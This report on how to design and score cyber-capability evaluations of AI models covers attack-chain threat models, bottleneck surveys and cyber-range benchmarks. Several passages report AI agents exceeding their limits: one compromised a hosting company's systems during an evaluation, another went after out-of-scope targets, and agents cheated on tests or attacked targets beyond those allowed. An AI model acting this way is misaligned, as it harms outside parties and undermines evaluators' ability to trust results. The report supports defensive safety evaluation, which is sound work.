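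Old incident records can help evaluators design tests for the "net new" criterion. A repeat of a 2020 ransomware attack wouldn't meet it, but the same attack might if a novice could carry it out, or if one gang could hit a thousand hospitals at once. An evaluator can take the steps and baseline from a recorded chain, change the attacker, scale or cost, and test whether AI makes the new version possible.

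The framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

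Chain B fits the High threshold well because it depends on exploiting flaws at scale. The most ambitious versions of Chain D are closer to Critical. Chain A fits neither threshold very well, since a gang that sends convincing invoices to small retailers doesn't need to find a flaw or defeat a hardened target. Commercial threat reports also tend to miss such victims, so neither the records nor the thresholds would draw much attention to them.

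A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework's High threshold requires automation, although AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. The wording doesn't strictly require automation, because it introduces its two examples with "including". But both examples involve automation, so an evaluator who built tests only from them would miss a model that made human attackers twice as productive. An uplift study with human participants would test for that.

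The same review said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Less than 17 months after OpenAI published the threshold, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model had met it. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working chains of exploits. This is strong evidence about one costly part of an attack, but it doesn't show how well Astra would choose a victim, move through a company's network or turn stolen data into money.

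For Astra, OpenAI names two routes to severe harm. In one, a malicious user develops exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems or attacks a hardened target from start to finish. In the other, the model itself takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. None of DeepMind's archetypes covers an attack without a human attacker, and few older records could have suggested such an archetype.

OpenAI did, however, use one incident to design a test. Its agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI had used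 lessons from the incident to improve Astra's safeguards and training, so it is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in a very different situation.

OpenAI's policy papers list more familiar threats. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) points to recent incidents involving disruption of critical infrastructure, large-scale ransomware, compromised software suppliers and state-backed groups. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* mentions stolen credentials, exploited flaws and faster attacks. Together, these lists roughly describe chains B, C and D. Unlike the documents in the British bank scheme, they don't link each test to the evidence behind it.

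OpenAI's stated method would allow that kind of link. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* quotes the company describing threat modelling as finding how attackers could use AI, where different attackers face bottlenecks and where a model might give them meaningful uplift. This is close to DeepMind's approach. OpenAI could publish a short table listing the attacker, target, supporting incidents and corresponding test for each priority case, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

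The priorities may soon change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to revise the framework to reflect more capable models and the environments they operate in. OpenAI still uses the existing levels, and has also rated its specialist model GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Once several models have passed the highest threshold, the label no longer helps evaluators tell them apart, so evaluators have to rely more on their choice of attack chains to do so.

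## Finding the costly steps in each chain

An evaluator who has chosen the chains still has too many steps to test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can now support attackers at several steps of an attack. But help with a step changes little if attackers could already do it quickly and for little money. The gang that robbed the furniture retailer might have spent three weeks preparing the program hidden in its false invoice and five minutes sending the email. A model that cut the preparation to an hour would let the gang attack far more often, whereas having a model send the email would save only five minutes.

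Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind therefore look for bottlenecks, which are steps that take a lot of time, human labour or specialist knowledge, or are hard to repeat against many targets. A bottleneck is worth testing if AI might make it much easier. Developers can use the same analysis to decide where safeguards matter most, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, because a model that refuses to help with a bottleneck denies attackers the help they most need.

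The DeepMind team drew up a list of candidate bottlenecks from Mandiant's reconstructions of real breaches, then surveyed security experts to check which steps are costly.

### Candidates from Mandiant's cases

The first method produced these lists.

| Archetype | Candidate bottlenecks |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Researching the target; making the malicious attachment or link; getting it to the target |
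| Malware | Writing it; evading detection; getting it onto computers; keeping it there; communicating with it covertly |
| Denial of service | Generating enough traffic; getting past defences; keeping the attack going; staying anonymous |
| Man-in-the-middle | Getting between the two parties; intercepting traffic; analysing it in real time; altering it; staying hidden |
| SQL injection | Finding a vulnerable input; writing a command that works; getting past firewalls; handling complicated cases; automating the work |
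| Zero-day attack | Finding the flaw; writing a reliable exploit; attacking before a patch appears; keeping the flaw secret; choosing targets |

These are specific enough to suggest tests, but there are 27 of them, and none has an amount attached. The malware list covers so much of the attack that it hardly narrows the choice of what to test. The phishing list covers too little, because it ends when the message reaches the victim.

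Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* gives a different list for targeted phishing. It includes choosing targets and writing the messages, but also moving through the victim's network, gaining higher privileges and finding the valuable data. The two lists clearly overlap only on researching targets. They differ partly because the two analyses end a phishing attack at different points, which is another reason to define each archetype by one specific chain before looking for its bottlenecks.

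### The survey of thirteen attacks

For the second method, the DeepMind team chose thirteen attacks that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. It left out attacks from before 2010 because defences have changed since then.

| Group | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Stuxnet (2010); Ukraine's power grid (2015) |
| Destructive attacks and ransomware | WannaCry (2017); NotPetya (2017); Ireland's health service (2021) |
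| Espionage by states | Duqu 2.0 (2015); the US Office of Personnel Management (2015); SolarWinds (2020); Storm-0558's intrusion at Microsoft (2023) |
| Major data breaches | Target (2013); Anthem (2015); Equifax (2017); Marriott (2018) |

Ten offensive security experts from Google each studied two of the attacks. Seven attacks had two experts and six had one. The team divided every attack into the seven phases of the kill chain and gave the experts a detailed description of what the attackers did and achieved in each phase.

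The experts then estimated how many human-days and what direct expenses, such as hardware, a cyber expert of median skill at Google would need to repeat each phase without AI tools. They gave ranges and rated their confidence in each estimate as low, medium or high. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker might need, so that the results wouldn't depend on repeating the original attackers' mistakes.

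The ideas of splitting the attack into phases and asking for ranges come from *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Haga et al., 2020), which proposes them for attacks with little historical data.

After the first round, any two experts who had studied the same attack saw each other's estimates and reasons and could revise their own. If only one expert had studied an attack, a second gave anonymous feedback.

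To compare the phases, Rodriguez and colleagues converted human-days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, presumably per year. At 250 working days a year, one human-day costs $2,000. They calculated each phase's share of the attack's total cost and counted a phase as a bottleneck if its share was at least 10 percent.

The 10 percent line is fairly low. If an attack's cost were spread evenly over seven phases, all seven would be bottlenecks at 14 percent each. The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the attack, since a phase with 16 percent of the cost stops being a bottleneck when it is split into two equal steps. Fewer steps will probably reach 10 percent if the evaluator uses ATT&CK's 15 tactics instead.

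### The results

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | Not given | 11.00% | $16,500 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
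| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

Weaponization and reconnaissance were the most common bottlenecks. In the major data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases, so an evaluation of a data-theft chain probably needs to cover more of its steps.

In the text, Rodriguez and colleagues say that the resources for each phase are averaged over the attacks in which that phase was a bottleneck. That can't be right for the whole table, because a bottleneck by definition takes at least 10 percent of the cost, and four of the phases average less than that.

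Each phase's average probably covers all thirteen attacks, including those in which the phase cost almost nothing, because the seven main percentages add up to 100.46. The phases' shares of any one attack must add up to 100 percent, so their averages over all thirteen attacks must too. The extra 0.46 is slightly more than rounding should produce, but too small to matter.

This makes weaponization look more important. If its average share of an attack's cost over thirteen attacks is 35.94 percent, its shares add up to about 467 percentage points. The four attacks in which it wasn't a bottleneck can account for at most 40 of those points, so its average share in the other nine must be between 47 and 52 percent.

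### One attack behind the largest figure

Actions on objectives, the final phase, has by far the highest average cost at $525,000. Almost all of that comes from the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers hid code in a software company's updates and used it to spy on the company's customers. Without SolarWinds, the average falls to $16,500, less than a tenth of the average for weaponization.

Assuming again that the averages cover all the attacks, the reader can work out what the experts thought the final phase of SolarWinds would cost:

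13 × $525,000 − 12 × $16,500 = $6.6 million

That is about thirteen years of work by one expert. The same calculation with the percentages puts the final phase of SolarWinds at 97 percent of the attack's cost, and all the earlier phases combined at about $200,000.

Average share is a better guide than average dollars to which phases are usually costly, because it counts each attack equally. The final phase ranks third by average share, with or without SolarWinds, and first by average dollars only because of that one attack. SolarWinds still matters, since the final phase of a long espionage campaign may really cost that much. For chain D in the invented example, which is long-term espionage, SolarWinds is more relevant than the average of the other twelve attacks.

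The final phase also combines several ATT&CK tactics, so its average can't show which of them took the most time. To choose a test, an evaluator would have to split up the phase and ask the experts again.

### How far to trust the estimates

Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. Even if the thirteen had been drawn at random, the true share among such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. The lower rows are based on two to four attacks each, so a few different cases could easily change their order.

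All ten experts worked for Google, so they may share habits and assumptions that the peer review wouldn't catch. The survey's imaginary attacker also works there, so the estimates leave out the effort of learning the necessary skills. A phase that takes a Google expert two days may be beyond a novice, and helping novices is one of the main ways AI could increase attacks. The survey measures time, labour and money much better than specialist knowledge.

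The assumed salary can also change which phase costs the most, even when the work is the same. Suppose one phase takes 50 days and no equipment, while another takes five days and $50,000 of equipment. At $2,000 a day, the first costs $100,000 and the second $60,000. For a gang whose members would otherwise earn $400 a day, the first costs $20,000 and the second $52,000.

Famous successful attacks are the right cases to study for someone worried about disasters, but they are a poor guide to ordinary crime. They also leave out failed attempts. If most attackers give up at a particular step, the few who got through may have been unusually good at it, which would make the step look easier than it is for everyone else.

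I think the most serious limit is that the experts estimated the cost of repeating each attack. They knew what had worked, while the original attackers had to find that out and pay for their failed attempts. If the dollar averages cover all thirteen attacks, the estimates for the twelve other than SolarWinds total about $4 million, and one of those twelve is Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. That total is believable as the cost of copying Stuxnet from a detailed description, but much less believable as the cost of inventing it. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, attackers often pay more to sabotage machinery than defenders pay to prevent it, and Stuxnet probably cost its attackers more than it cost the defenders.

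Most of the uncounted effort of invention probably belongs to reconnaissance and weaponization, where attackers study the target and work out how to break in. If so, counting it would strengthen the main finding. Two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study had sought help with malware, which also points towards weaponization. SaferAI's models don't contradict this, even though Execution, Impact and Initial Access gained most in them. The models assumed that preparation always succeeds, so they couldn't capture any increase in its chance of success from AI.

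I'd trust the survey's finding that preparation is often expensive, but I wouldn't rely on its order for the last four phases. A useful follow-up would be to ask breach investigators from several firms to estimate the costs of a set of ordinary invoice frauds and ransomware attacks, including some that failed.

### What attackers can buy

The survey describes an expert doing the work, but many criminals buy what they need. Haga and colleagues account for this by drawing a tree for each phase. The attacker needs every resource in the tree, such as a skill, a piece of hardware or a stolen password, but can choose how to get each one. In their example of an attack on a ship's navigation system, the attacker needs a copy of the system to study and could either buy the real unit for $10,000 to $30,000 or run a cheaper software simulation.

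AI gives an attacker one more way to get a resource, and it makes the attack cheaper only if it costs less than the cheapest option the attacker already had. Suppose a Google expert would take five weeks to write the furniture gang's hidden program, at a cost of $50,000, but the gang can buy a good enough one for $500. A model that writes it for free saves the gang $500. The same model might save the whole $50,000 for a state that needs a program nobody has seen before. An evaluator should therefore ask what the attacker in the chain would have paid, and look at criminal prices as well as experts' time.

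### Why a cheap step can still stop an attack

Command and control accounted for only 6.4 percent of the cost on average. But a gang that spends weeks on an invoice to get a program onto a clerk's computer gains nothing if the program can't contact the gang's server. A low-cost step can also be difficult. A thief may need only ten minutes to ask a helpdesk for a new password, but fail nineteen times out of twenty.

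Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances for all the phases it requires, as SaferAI does. In that calculation, a phase with a 5 percent chance of success limits the whole attack to 5 percent, however little it costs. Alternatives work differently. If an attacker can get in either by phishing or by exploiting a flaw, the chance of getting in is:

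1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by exploiting a flaw)

With invented chances of 30 percent for phishing and 20 percent for the flaw, the attacker gets in 44 percent of the time. If AI doubles the second chance to 40 percent, the total rises to 58 percent. The model has become twice as good at one route, but the attacker gets in only about a third more often, because some of those victims would have fallen for the phishing anyway. (This assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently.)

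Defenders can exploit the steps that have no alternative. One of the eight security professionals who tried Haga and colleagues' tool was struck that making a single resource unavailable would stop the whole attack. Others replied, reasonably, that many resources can't be made unavailable. Defenders can't stop a gang from getting an email address, for example.

How much a low-effort step matters in an evaluation depends on who is attacking. If the threat model has an AI system working alone, failure at any required step stops it, so the evaluator has to check the low-effort steps too. If a person is directing the attack, they can often do such a step themselves in a few minutes, so a model's failure there doesn't show that AI can't help with the attack.

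### When the bottleneck moves

Suppose AI eliminated the cost of weaponization. If we treat the survey's averages as one typical attack, the total cost would fall by only about 36 percent. Reconnaissance's share of the total would rise from 19 to 30 percent. Exploitation and delivery would rise to 15 and 13 percent, putting both above the 10 percent line, though neither had become harder. An evaluator who still tested only weaponization would be measuring progress on a step that no longer added to the cost of an attack.

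A limit on the number of attacks can be even tighter. Suppose the furniture gang can send 50 invoices a week, which get it into five retailers' networks. It has time to search all five, but can find buyers for only three stolen databases. If a model lets it send 500 invoices, it might get into 50 networks, but it still has time to search only five and buyers for only three databases. If another model then searches all 50 networks, the gang still sells only three databases, but it may do more harm because it can pick the three most valuable out of 50.

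Golden Gate Institute bases its forecasts on this kind of limit. It expects AI to increase a type of attack significantly only if AI helps with every step that limits the rate, defenders don't gain as much from the same advance, and nothing outside the chain, such as policing or victims becoming harder to fool, counteracts the increase. It criticises the DeepMind work for leaving out the balance between attackers and defenders, and less technical work such as laundering the money. The second omission is easy to fix. The kill chain ends when the attackers reach their objective, so an evaluator studying crime for profit should add a step for getting paid.

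This way of thinking also changes which steps matter. The furniture gang prepares its hidden program once and can reuse it against hundreds of retailers, so the preparation per victim soon becomes small. Searching a network or negotiating a ransom takes new work for each victim. Weaponization can therefore take the most work in a single attack without limiting how often a gang can attack. The DeepMind team lists the difficulty of repeating a step among its four costs, but the survey question was about repeating one attack. An evaluator can separate one-time work from work repeated for each victim by asking the experts how much effort the first victim would take, and then how much the hundredth would.

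Zero-day attacks show how quickly a list of bottlenecks can become outdated. In 2025, the DeepMind list began with finding the flaw and writing a reliable exploit. OpenAI's Astra has since done both against a hardened browser and operating system. If other models can do the same, the remaining steps on the list may become the harder ones, such as choosing targets and striking before a patch appears. The survey's estimates of the work required without AI should stay useful for much longer, because that baseline no longer changes. But the evaluator has to re-estimate the work that remains with AI whenever a model clearly gets past a step.

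The bottleneck might also shift to something outside the attack chain. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that most parts of an attack used to need skilled people, from identifying the target to tricking the victim. On that view, attackers are held back by a shortage of skilled people rather than by any one step, and an AI system that could replace those people would ease many steps at once. Attackers would then be limited by things like the supply of worthwhile victims, the number of buyers for stolen data and the risk of arrest, none of which an evaluator can measure by testing a model.

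## Building the tests and scoring them

Once evaluators have identified a step that takes attackers a lot of effort, they still have to design a test of it. The gang that robbed the furniture retailer had to search the company's network for the customer database, and an evaluator could build that search so that almost any model passes or so that none does. The table shows one set of design choices.

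| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Find the customer database and copy out its records |
| Starting knowledge | Control of one clerk's computer, but no map of the network and no administrator's password |
| Environment | Thirty computers, most holding nothing useful, with invented staff, files and customers |
| Defences | Antivirus software and ordinary logging; in a second version, someone also watches for intruders |
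| Success condition | A marked set of invented records reaches a server that the evaluator controls |
| Human baseline | People about as skilled as the gang attempt the same search without AI |

The test has to make the model carry out the search, because answering questions about it is much easier. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that leading models scored about 70 percent on tests of security knowledge but only 20 to 40 percent in contests where they had to attack and defend at the same time.

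Each entry in the table should come from the recorded chain if possible. Where the record has a gap, the evaluator has to invent an entry and should label it as invented. For example, the harvesting step in the six-hour credential theft needs two versions, one in which the model has to exploit flaws and one in which the passwords are already exposed.

### How the choices change the result

The information an AI system is given at the start can double its score. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on the same tasks with different amounts of information. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's programming agent Codex, exploited on average 16.1 percent of the flaws in a set of web applications when given only each application's address, and 33.0 percent when given more concrete hints, such as which pages were vulnerable. The lower figure is a better guide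 to what an outside attacker could do, and the higher one to what an attacker with inside information could do.

The test environment needs some decoys, machines that play no part in the attack. In the company networks that Liu and colleagues built, 113 of the 156 machines are decoys. The AI systems wasted a lot of effort on machines with no exploitable weakness, which a test without decoys would not have revealed.

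Evaluators want a success condition that a computer can check. Liu and colleagues plant a random secret in a database and check whether the AI system read it. They also check that the system used the intended flaw, so that it gets no credit for finding a different one. This second check makes sense when measuring one skill, but real attackers don't care which flaw they use, so a test of a whole attack chain should accept any route that stays within the test network.

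Automatic checks also miss cheating. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) saw agents retrieve published solutions and go beyond the targets they were allowed to attack. Someone therefore has to review what the model did, at least in the runs that count as successes.

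Evaluators often estimate the human baseline instead of measuring it. An estimate of how long a professional would take helps rank tasks by difficulty, but it doesn't show how much a model helps a small gang. Measuring that requires an uplift study, in which people with and without the model work in the same environment with the same time limit. Running the model alone as well shows whether the people contribute anything.

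The evaluator also has to limit how long the model can keep trying. The DeepMind team allowed 30 commands per challenge. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) on its longest tests, and has found a model still improving at that limit. The limit should reflect the resources of the attacker in the threat model, which may be very different for a hobbyist and a state.

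### DeepMind's 50 challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind worked with an outside company, Pattern Labs, on 50 new challenges. They avoided existing puzzles because a model might have seen the answers in training. They describe three types of challenge.

- *Vulnerability detection and exploitation.* The model has to find and use a flaw in a single service, machine or application.
- *Evasion.* The model has to complete a task without being noticed by monitoring software.
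- *Network attack simulation.* The model has to reach a broader goal in a network of several machines, which may require it to plan and adapt.

The exploitation challenges are narrow so that a model has to exploit the flaw and can't, for example, steal a password instead. This measures one skill more cleanly, but it removes a choice that a real attacker would have.

The team built the challenges from security "first principles" instead of reconstructing particular incidents. Each challenge tests at least one skill that the team considered a bottleneck, so its link to the records is indirect. A reader can't trace a challenge back to a specific breach that justified it, although a bank's testers could do this with their tests under the British scheme.

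The model tested was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now outdated. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges according to the current version of the paper, and 12 according to the first version. Those 12 were both of the trivial challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. The model succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs, or 16 percent. That is lower than 12 out of 50 (24 percent), presumably because a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of its runs.

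Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor significantly help with a high-impact one. That was a reasonable reading of the results at the time, but it is not evidence about current models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses nearly the same category names, though the challenges may differ. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on network attack simulation, 100 percent on vulnerability research and exploitation, and 52 percent on evasion.

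### Two archetypes without a test

The first version of the DeepMind paper lists 32 sample challenges by technique and describes the other 18 as variants of them. Every phase of the kill chain has at least three of the listed challenges. The list includes SQL injection, cross-site scripting and man-in-the-middle attacks. Phishing and denial of service are two of the seven archetypes, but no listed challenge involves deceiving a person or flooding a service with traffic.

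Some attacks are harder to turn into tests than others. A challenge with a hidden flag works well when the target is a computer, but a phishing test needs human targets or a convincing substitute for them. A test that involves flooding a service mostly measures how much traffic the attacker can generate, which is expensive to simulate and depends less on the model.

Still, the omission weakens the claim that the benchmark represents real attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues' tests cover every phase, but not every archetype they chose. A model could become far better at deceiving people without its score changing. Phishing is a particularly bad archetype to miss because it was the most common AI-assisted way into networks in the data Anthropic supplied to Verizon.

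The tests are also unevenly spread across the phases. Eight of the 32 samples fall under exploitation and only four under weaponization, although the team's own survey found weaponization much costlier. Some of those four aren't really preparation. One is the use of valid accounts, which ATT&CK treats as a way of getting in. The paper names malware development among the skills it covers, so other challenges may include some preparation work.

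The table below makes such gaps easy to see by comparing the 32 samples, step by step, with the four invented chains from earlier sections. It relies on the technique names, so someone with access to the challenges might change a few entries.

| Chain | Research the victim | Get in or deceive | Search the network | Stay hidden | Steal or damage | Get paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Payment fraud by phishing | No test | No test | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | No test |
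| B. Mass exploitation for credentials | Tested | Tested | Tested | Partly | Tested | No test |
| C. Ransomware | Tested | Tested | Tested | Partly | Partly | No test |
| D. Long-term espionage | Partly | Tested | Tested | Partly | Tested | Not needed |

Chain A has the most records but no tests. "Partly" under "Stay hidden" means the challenges test whether a model can avoid detection during one task, which is easier than avoiding it for months. The table also can't show whether a model can attack a thousand victims in the same way, which is what makes chain B dangerous.

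An evaluator can use different kinds of tests for different gaps. AISI has developed a separate method for measuring how models help with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, and a similar method could fill most of row A. If a gap has to stay, the evaluator should print "not tested" beside that chain so that nobody mistakes the gap for a low score.

### Where the multi-step scenarios come from

The table also shows that testing each step separately doesn't test the whole chain. Evaluators use cyber ranges for that.

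AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished it in six of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten.

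Ten attempts are too few to rank these models with much confidence. A model that finishes three of ten might have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and one that finishes six might have a rate from about 26 to 88 percent.

The scenario seems to come from expert design. In a talk titled *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described a move from adapting public puzzles to building custom ranges inspired by what risk modelling required. The security company SpecterOps, on its *Cyber Ranges for AI* page, quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building them. People who break into networks for a living know a lot about real attacks, so the range may well be realistic. But AISI's April report doesn't link the 32 steps to any recorded incident, so readers can't judge from it how common such an attack is.

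Six security experts built AgentCyberRange, a benchmark from Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in China. It has a set of web applications and eight simulated company networks. The web applications contain 110 flaws, of which 56 were already public, 18 were undisclosed and 36 were planted by the researchers. Using real flaws makes the individual steps realistic, but the choice of steps may not be representative, because many published flaws are never used in an attack. The benchmark also leaves out phishing, other social engineering, cloud account abuse and attacks through software suppliers.

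Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues come closest to building tests from incident records. They used some scenarios that copy the campaigns of particular state-backed groups, but outsiders can't compare the two because the scenarios aren't public.

| Test | Origin of the scenario | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 50 challenges | Expert design, guided by archetypes and bottlenecks | Monitoring software in the evasion challenges |
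| AISI's The Last Ones | Expert design, inspired by risk modelling | No active defenders or defensive software |
| AgentCyberRange, web applications | Published, undisclosed and planted flaws | None described |
| AgentCyberRange, company networks | Expert design with known types of weakness | Antivirus, decoy services or a simulated defender in some networks |
| Scenarios in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Existing training ranges; some copy recorded campaigns | None in one set of runs, AI defenders in another |

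An evaluator who wants a range to represent the records could keep the expert design and add a column to the plan for the source of each step. An investigator may have recorded the step, someone may have inferred it because the attack couldn't have worked without it, or the designer may have added it to make the range playable.

### Testing with defenders present

AISI notes that in The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the results don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The British government similarly warns in *When AI leaves the lab* that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

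Defences can greatly change a test's result. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI attacker against the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker's success rate across the scenarios ranged from 41 to 100 percent without defenders and from 0 to 55 percent with them. In one military scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines without defenders and none with them. In a company scenario, defenders cut the attacker's speed to a third and the number of machines it took over by 45 percent.

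These figures probably overstate the defenders' success somewhat. Some runs lasted only an hour, so a defender could win by causing a delay that wouldn't stop an attacker who had a month. The researchers also work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges, and would benefit if evaluators decided they needed defended ranges. But the effect is too large to ignore, and AISI also plans to add defences because undefended ranges will soon stop distinguishing the best models from one another.

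In AgentCyberRange, when antivirus software removed a malicious file, AI systems could often alter the file and regain access, but they repeatedly set off decoy services and left warnings in the logs. An evaluator who recorded only whether the attack succeeded would miss those warnings, which a real defender might have acted on within minutes. It is worth also recording when the first alarm went off and how far the attack had got by then.

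The right level of defence for a test depends on the victim. A regional furniture retailer may have antivirus software but nobody watching the logs, while a bank may have a team on duty all night. Running the same attack chain against both levels of defence is more informative than using an average of the two, which doesn't match any real company.

### Why an average can mislead

Suppose an attack has five steps and a model's success rates on them are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.74, which sounds like a capable attacker. But the model has to complete all five, and if the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of that is:

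0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.066

The model completes about one attack in 15. Steps often aren't independent, since a model that has understood a network in one step may do better in the next, but the weak step still limits the overall chance of success to at most 0.1.

Averages across skills have the same problem. Irregular's three scores for Astra average 84 percent, compared with 77 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost all of the rise comes from exploitation and network attacks, while evasion rose only from 51 to 52 percent. If attacks on well-defended companies fail because of poor evasion, the higher average may make little difference there.

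In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69 percent) in The Last Ones, but completed all 32 in only three of ten attempts. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed across all ten attempts, so the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average.

The 69 percent counts every step after the model got stuck as a failure, although the model never attempted those steps, so it also can't be used as the chance of passing each step. Multiplying it across 32 steps would give less than one chance in 100,000 of finishing, but the model finished three times in ten. A model that passed each step it reached 96 percent of the time would finish about 30 percent of its runs.

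When a model gets stuck early in a range, the later steps go untested, so the result can understate what the model is able to do. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. By May, the newer version had finished the range in three of ten attempts. Evaluators can avoid this problem by also starting some runs partway through, with the earlier steps already done.

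The results should still include partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, so developers can see where runs tend to stop and how close a model is to finishing. But the completion rate is the better measure of what an attacker could do with the model alone.

### When a person takes over the weak step

Many attackers won't leave the model alone. If a person takes over the step with the 0.1 success rate and always succeeds, the chance of completing the attack becomes:

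0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.66

That is ten times higher, although the model and its scores are the same. Even if the person succeeds only half the time, the chance is 0.33. A developer that correctly reported that its model completes 7 percent of attacks would greatly understate the danger from a gang that uses it.

Having people do some of the steps in a test only works if the attacker could do those steps too. Most gangs can get someone to phone a helpdesk, but few can find an unknown flaw in a hardened browser. The evaluator should therefore list the steps that the attacker in the threat model could do, and have people with that level of skill do them.

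The hints in AgentCyberRange are a rough substitute for this kind of help. On the company networks, they raised GPT-5.5's average success rate from 31.7 to 46.3 percent. This rate measures progress through the networks, not the share of networks the model took over completely. The hints came from people who already knew the answers, which a real gang wouldn't, but a person in a gang could do more than give hints. The true effect of human help might therefore be larger or smaller.

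Repeated attempts can also make up for a weak step. A model with a 10 percent chance of completing a step has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, which would raise the chance of completing the five-step attack to 43 percent. Retrying helps only if failures don't alert the defender or lock the attacker out, so the number of tries a test allows should depend on the defences. GPT-5.5 exploited an average of 16.1 percent of the web flaws per run, but 28.2 percent in at least one of three runs. The second figure is closer to what a patient attacker would achieve against an unmonitored website.

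### The cost differential score

Rodriguez and colleagues propose a cost differential score that would combine the cost reductions from all the tests, but they don't give an exact formula for it or report a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their main published results are success rates, which can't show a saving unless someone also measures what the same work costs without AI.

A simple way to bring cost and success together is to calculate:

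cost per successful attack = cost of one attempt / chance of success

Suppose each attempt by the model in the five-step example costs $50. At a success rate of 0.066, one successful attack costs about $760. If a person spends an hour on the weak step in each attempt, and the gang values that hour at $50, each attempt costs $100, but one success costs only about $150, about a fifth as much as without the extra labour.

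Suppose that without AI the gang needs three days of work, worth $1,200, for each attempt and succeeds half the time. One success then costs $2,400. The model alone cuts that by 68 percent, and the model with an hour of human help cuts it by 94 percent. An evaluator who tested only the model alone would estimate this gang's cost per success at about five times its actual level. The formula leaves out the risk of arrest and the risk that a failed attempt might alert victims, which could make a method that often fails less attractive than its low cost implies.

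Combining several chains into one score requires weights, and these can affect the score more than the test results do. Suppose a model cuts the cost of chain A by 50 percent, B by 20 percent, C by 10 percent and D by nothing. The table shows the combined score with different weights from the earlier example.

| How the evaluator combines the chains | Average cost reduction |
|---|---|
| By share of recorded attacks | 36% |
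| By share of total harm | 4% |
| By share of recorded attacks, with A untested and counted as zero | 6% |
| By share of recorded attacks, with A untested and left out | 15% |

Weighting by records gives A most of the influence on the score, while weighting by harm gives most of it to C and D. In the last two rows, the phishing test is missing, and the same model's score falls from 36 percent to 15 or 6 percent, depending on how the evaluator handles the missing test.

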